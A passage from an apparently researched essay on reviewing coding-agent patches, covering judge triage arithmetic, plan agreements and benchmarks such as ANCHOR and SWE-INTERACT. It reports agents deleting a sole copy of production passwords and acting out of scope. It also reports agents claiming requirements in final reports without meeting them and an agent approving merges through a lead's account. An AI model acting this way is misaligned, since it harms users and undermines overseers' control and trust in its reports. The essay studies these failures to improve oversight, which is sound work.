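The hours saved depend on how long a review takes. The four maintainers recorded their review times, but the published results don't include them, so we assume 15 minutes per patch. At that rate, reading all 100 patches would take 25 hours, and reading only the 44 would take 11. Someone who reviews for eight hours a week would need about three weeks for the full set and about a week and a half for the 44.

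The project saves 14 hours but misses 8 violations, so it saves an hour and 45 minutes for each one it misses. Triage is worthwhile if the average missed violation takes less time than that to find and repair later. A clumsy variable name probably does, but a file lock that silently fails could take far longer.

Triage becomes more attractive when violations are rare. If only 10 of the 100 patches violate a norm, the same judge flags 26 patches and misses 2 violations. People read for six and a half hours, and triage saves them more than nine hours of reading for each violation missed, even though most of the flags are false alarms.

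Triage will save less time if the flagged patches are also harder to review. If a violation takes 25 minutes to review and an acceptable patch takes 10, reviewing every patch takes 26.7 hours and reviewing only the flagged ones takes 15.3. Triage then saves 43% of the time instead of 56%.

So far, the calculation has assumed that people are always right. Suppose instead that they catch 80% of the violations they read and wrongly refuse 32% of acceptable patches, the share of merged human patches that the four maintainers turned down. If their errors are independent of the judge's, the results are:

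| | Violations merged | Acceptable patches refused | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers read all 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Perfect reviewers read the 44 flagged patches | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Fallible reviewers read all 100 | 8 | 19 | 25 |
| Fallible reviewers read the 44 flagged patches | 14 | 4 | 11 |
| Nobody reads them, and the judge decides | 8 | 12 | 0 |

With fallible reviewers, triage lets in about 6 extra violations instead of 8, and 15 fewer acceptable patches are refused. The last row looks better still, but it assumes that the judge catches violations at the same rate as people and raises fewer false alarms. The 32% may well make reviewers look worse than they are, since they normally have test results in front of them. The table also counts a refusal as a lost patch, but a maintainer's refusal is often a request for changes, which an agent may be able to make in minutes.

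The result also depends on whether reviewers and the judge miss the same violations. If the 8 violations that reviewers miss are the same 8 that the judge passes, triage lets in no more than a full reading would. If none overlap, it lets in 16. Both are likely to miss faults that don't show in the diff, such as those involving a default that distant callers rely on.

Reading fewer patches could also make people more careful. In the example, fallible reviewers with triage stop 64% of all violations. If the workload of reading all 100 patches meant they caught only half of the violations, 20 would get through, compared with 14 under triage. He and colleagues' finding that silent approvals doubled makes this plausible, but they didn't measure how many violations reviewers caught under either workload.

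A team can estimate what the judge misses by also reading some of the patches it passes. In the example, 8 of those 56 contain violations. Reading 14 of the 56 at random would take three and a half hours. Perfect reviewers would find two of the 8 on average and would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. Total review time would then be 14.5 hours, well below the 25 needed to read everything.

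## Can the expectations be agreed before the code is written?

By the time a reviewer objects to a broad exception handler, an agent has already written it and someone has spent time reading it. If the user and the agent had agreed beforehand which errors `lock()` should let through, the reviewer would have had less to find. Current tools offer three ways to reach such an agreement: a file of standing instructions, a plan the user approves, and questions the agent asks.

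### Instruction files, plans and questions

An instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` applies to every task in a project. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes it as a static document that loads at the start of a session. Nobody has to repeat the rules, but their author wrote them without knowing what the next task would be. The file therefore works well for general rules like "run the tests with pytest" but poorly for details like which exceptions a particular function should catch.

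A *plan agreement* covers a single task. It is a description of the intended change that the user approves before the agent edits any code. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares the planning features of four coding agents: Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and the agent in VS Code. In all four, the user switches planning on, and the agent can ask clarifying questions before it writes the plan.

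In Claude Code, the user can comment on the plan or edit it in a text editor. When approving the plan, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). With one option, the user reviews every edit. Another switches to "auto mode", in which a classifier helps decide what the agent may do without asking, so the user can approve the plan and stop reviewing individual edits with the same keystroke.

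*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) documents that some open-source projects also keep agents' plans after the session ends, in a folder called `.cursor/plans`. A later reviewer can then compare the diff with what the agent proposed.

A clarifying question settles one decision. In the download example, the agent could ask whether every caller of `fetch()` should wait 60 seconds or only the import job. The user can answer in a few words without having foreseen the problem, but the agent has to notice that there is a decision to make.

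### A plan for the Django lock

This short plan would have ruled out the broad exception handler in Django's `lock()`:

```
Goal: lock() reports whether it obtained the lock.

1. lock() returns True when flock() succeeds.
2. lock() returns False only if the file is busy and the caller
   passed LOCK_NB. Catch BlockingIOError and nothing wider.
3. Every other OSError still reaches the caller.
4. unlock() returns True on success and catches nothing.
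5. Tests: a second non-blocking lock on a busy file returns False;
   an invalid file descriptor still raises OSError.
6. Release notes: callers that caught BlockingIOError must now
   check the return value.

Leave the Windows version alone.
```

The fix proposed in the bug report contradicts lines 2, 3 and 4, and it would fail the second test in line 5. But the author of this plan had to know a good deal already:

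| What the author had to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| `flock()` returns `None` on success | The bug report |
| `BlockingIOError` covers a busy file but not the other failures | Python's documentation |
| Locking fails for other reasons, for example on some network drives | The Linux manual and old Django tickets |
| Some callers write to the file without checking the return value | The example at the top of the source file |
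| Outside packages rely on the exception | Other people's code |
| Callers should see a change only when the file is busy | Nowhere, until the maintainers decided it |

An agent could look up the first four rows. It could find some of the outside packages but never be sure it had found them all. The last row is a decision, so the agent can only ask about it or guess.

A vaguer plan, such as "Make `lock()` return True if it gets the lock and False if it doesn't", would have been useless because it describes both versions equally well, and a busy maintainer would probably approve it. An agent that followed the bug report closely might instead write "catch `OSError` and return False". This plan is more specific, but the user would have to know why it was wrong.

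One possible remedy is to require every plan to list what callers see after each kind of failure, before and after the change. A maintainer who had never thought about invalid file descriptors would then see that the change makes the code silently return False for them. The experiments below don't test this suggestion.

### Do agents follow the rules they receive?

Yu and colleagues gave agents the design constraints for each issue in SWE-Shield and asked them to refine their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, a net improvement on about 16 of roughly 250 issues. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. After the revision, GPT-5 passed slightly more tests and the other models passed fewer. One constraint was to reuse existing functions for finding a minimum and maximum. The revised patch used them, but not as its first option, and it sometimes still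 fell back on its own version.

The agents had better information than most plans would contain, because people had already vetted the constraints. But the agents had to rework a finished patch, which may be harder than starting with the constraints. This makes the experiment closer to review feedback than to prior agreement. It also compares the refined patches only with the originals, so some of the change may come from having a second attempt.

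In *ANCHOR*, the agents get the rules at the start. Its 358 tasks come with 2,836 requirements of the kind a senior engineer might state, such as editing only one directory or reproducing the bug before fixing it. Another 600 checks cover how requirements relate, such as whether the agent did two things in the right order. The best of the 19 combinations of model and agent program, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but passed every check on only 19.0% of the tasks.

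The second figure is low partly because each task has nearly ten checks. Opus passed 69.0% of all checks, so if its failures were independent, it would pass a full list only about 3% of the time. The actual 19.0% suggests that its failures cluster on certain tasks. A task also counts as a failure if two requirements conflict and the agent correctly sacrifices the less important one.

Opus still completed 43.6% of the tasks, so it failed at least one check in more than half of those it completed. Across 14 of the combinations, agents met 66.6% of the limits on what to change, 56.6% of the testing requirements and 41.0% of the output and reporting requirements. A limit such as "don't edit other directories" may be easier to meet because the agent can satisfy it by doing nothing there.

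Five engineers judged 94% of a sample of the requirements feasible, so impossible requirements explain little of this. A language model judged the less mechanical checks. Its verdicts matched the engineers' on 89.4% of a separate sample, but they were less reliable on the order of events.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions in standing files well and tested and explored more as a result, but the files did not significantly improve task performance. This is weak evidence against the files, because a design rule can improve a patch without changing any test result. Still, with only such a file to guide it, Sharma's agent broke a rule on about a third of its tasks.

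### Does planning first help?

Planning might help an agent even when nobody reads the plan. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 large refactorings from open-source projects, which changed 92 files each on average. In one version of each task, the agent received a detailed description of the refactoring (about 1,900 characters). In the other, it received only a general area to improve (about 38 characters).

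Static rules check whether the agent removed the code patterns that the developers had removed and introduced the ones they had introduced. The alignment score is

$$A = \text{PASS} \times \text{IFR},$$

where PASS is 1 if the tests show no major regression and 0 otherwise, and IFR is the share of rules that the patch satisfies. A working patch that satisfies 20 of 80 rules scores 0.25, and a patch that breaks the tests scores 0. GPT-5.2 had the highest score when it planned first, and also when it had the full description:

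| How GPT-5.2 worked | Alignment |
|---|---|
| General area only, straight to code | 7.9% |
| General area only, with its own plan first | 15.1% |
| General area only, with a judge choosing among several of its plans | 20.6% |
| Detailed description of the refactoring | 69.6% |

The judge in the third row was shown what the developers had done, so it resembles a user who can recognise the best plan but adds nothing to it. Its choice added only about five points over a single plan, while the detailed description added far more. For a user with a particular design in mind, approving one of the agent's ideas is much less effective than describing the design.

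Planning also helped some models more than others. The average gain across all five models was about 2.2 points, so the four models other than GPT-5.2 gained an average of only about one point. For three of the models, planning made the patches two to three times as large. Pass rates fell by up to 23 points, although GPT-5.2's did not fall.

Larger patches were appropriate here, because without a plan the agents tended to make minimal changes that didn't solve the problem. In a bug fix, planning's tendency to produce larger patches could lead to over-editing. However, planning made GPT-5.5's code less verbose in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment.

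When the agents had the detailed description, they stayed about as close to the task as people did. For GPT-5.2, 48.4% of the changed lines matched the rules, compared with 48.5% for the developers. Alignment scores were low in the other version, but Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that a refactoring different from the developers' may have been just as good.

### Will the agent ask?

A small scope-discipline test used three versions of one feature request, which was to add an "expedite" priority to a program whose two queues, one for returns and one for the warehouse, share a function for interpreting priorities. The project's documents limited the new priority to returns in one version, approved it for the whole platform in another, and left the question open in the third.

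With a stated boundary, the agents took the required route in all 12 runs. Without one, 5 of 9 asked which boundary was intended and stopped, as required. The other four edited the code without asking, two for returns only and two in the shared function, and all four patches passed every test. The prompt had told the agents to ask if an ambiguity prevented a defensible solution.

Nine runs on one artificial task are too few to estimate how often agents ask, and the combinations of model and agent program differed widely. The test does show that a smaller change isn't always safer. If the new priority was meant for the whole platform, a patch that covers only returns leaves the warehouse without it.

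In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues studied actions with more immediate consequences. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agent programs they tested deleted the passwords along with the temporary files.

They ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with two versions of the prompt, identical except that one contained a section stating what the user had authorised. These are the shares of runs in which the agent did something outside its scope:

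| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that stating the scope changes what a benchmark measures. An agent that is told the limits only has to match its actions to the text, rather than infer the limits from the situation. ANCHOR's 70.1% and the 12 successful runs in the scope test therefore measure how well agents follow stated limits. An agent that does well on these tests may still do badly when the user leaves the limits out, as is usual with an implied norm.

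The result is a good reason for users to write the limits down, though the benefit may be smaller in general. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked, and when the researchers also randomly varied the wording, files and other details, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

The agent program mattered more than the model. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, went out of scope in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The rates in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4 to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. It is less clear whether stopping to ask would also prevent design mistakes, because an agent can more easily recognise that deleting a file is risky than that a catch block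 is too broad.

### Requirements that arrive late

Users often don't state everything at the start, even when they know it. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, converted 75 tasks from other benchmarks into conversations with a simulated user. This user, also a language model, starts with a short request, reads the agent's plan, inspects its code and reveals the remaining requirements gradually. The researchers based its manner on the most common kind of user in a collection of real coding sessions. The final tests are the same as for the original tasks:

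| | Full requirements at the start | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tasks solved | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5, cost per attempt | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, tasks solved | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, cost per attempt | $5.09 | $11.80 |

Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the cost per solved task, which rises from about $6 to $40 for GPT-5.5 and from about $10 to $44 for Opus. This supports settling requirements early, but the full instructions came from benchmark authors who already knew exactly what the finished code should do. A real user may discover some requirements only by looking at a first version.

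A more forthcoming user helped only a little. When the simulated user supplied requirements on request, each of these models solved 29.3% of the tasks. The agents often failed even when they had the information. A model identified the causes of 287 failed attempts. Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of those causes. Another 12% were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault in the benchmark.

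Raghavendra and colleagues also scored the agents' initial plans against a list of the task's goals. Given only a brief request, the best models produced plans that covered more than 80% of the goals. On one task, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19, given the same request and repository. A user who approved Gemini's plan without knowing what was missing would have agreed to very little of the task.

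In another session, the simulated user approved a plan with one correction, that a constructor should also return an error. After the agent had written the code, the user objected to the configuration fields, the names of some counters and the method for opening a stream, and then asked for a missing method. All four points concerned the public interface and could have gone into the plan. The simulator is designed to withhold requirements, so we can't tell from this session how often this happens with real users.

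### What agreement costs

An agreement takes the user's time, and the time is worthwhile only if it prevents enough trouble. If reading a plan takes $t$ minutes and reduces the chance of a violation by $d$, it pays for itself when the average violation takes more than $t/d$ minutes to find and repair. Suppose reading takes three minutes and the reduction is the 6.35 points that Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved in SWE-Shield. The break-even point is then

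$$\frac{3}{0.0635} \approx 47 \text{ minutes}.$$

The calculation leaves out other benefits of a plan, such as solving more tasks. None of these studies measured how much user approval reduces violations, so the reduction in the calculation comes from an experiment that didn't involve plans.

Questions and approvals also cause delay. In the scope test, the five runs that asked a question finished nothing, because nobody answered. A user who starts an agent in the evening would find a question waiting in the morning. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that requiring approval for every edit and command added latency and friction at the software company. Developers started in that mode and gradually switched to letting the agent work alone. Zup then added a planning mode for complex or risky tasks, in which the developer reviews the strategy once before the agent changes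 anything.

Approving one plan should be less tiring than approving fifty commands, but supervision still takes effort. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their workload decreased. People may also read approval requests less closely as the number in a session grows. This is plausible, but the study proposes it only as a hypothesis for future work and didn't measure it.

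An approval may not come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup. The startup required someone other than the author to approve each merge, but in 71 of 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

The handbook for Claude Code warns users not to approve a plan just because it is "long or confident". A long plan can also hide an omission, since a reader can check 30 sensible steps and never notice that the plan doesn't mention what happens when locking fails.

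### Checking the result against the plan

Agents may not keep to an agreement, since the ANCHOR results and the forgotten requirements in SWE-INTERACT show that they often break even clear instructions. Asking the agent whether it followed the plan isn't enough either, because agents in ANCHOR met requirements on output and reporting least often. The judge in ANCHOR was also more lenient than the engineers when an agent acknowledged a requirement in its final report without acting on it.

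A good plan makes the check easier. For the Django lock, a search of the code can confirm that `lock()` catches only `BlockingIOError`, and the two tests in line 5 can confirm how it behaves. Someone still has to read the release note to see whether it would warn the right people. If the plan had contained only "handle errors appropriately", the reviewer would have to judge the patch without a stated rule.

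The plan can also be wrong. Django merged a version that matches lines 1 to 4, and it still broke django-cron. If an agent finds such a problem halfway through, it should stop and propose a change to the plan. Following the plan would do harm, and departing from it without saying so would make the approval meaningless.

A reviewer who has the plan can look for planned changes that are missing from the diff, and for changes in the diff that the plan doesn't account for. The second check is particularly useful for catching over-editing. A renamed variable or an extra fallback may be necessary, but the agent now has to explain why it went beyond what the user approved.
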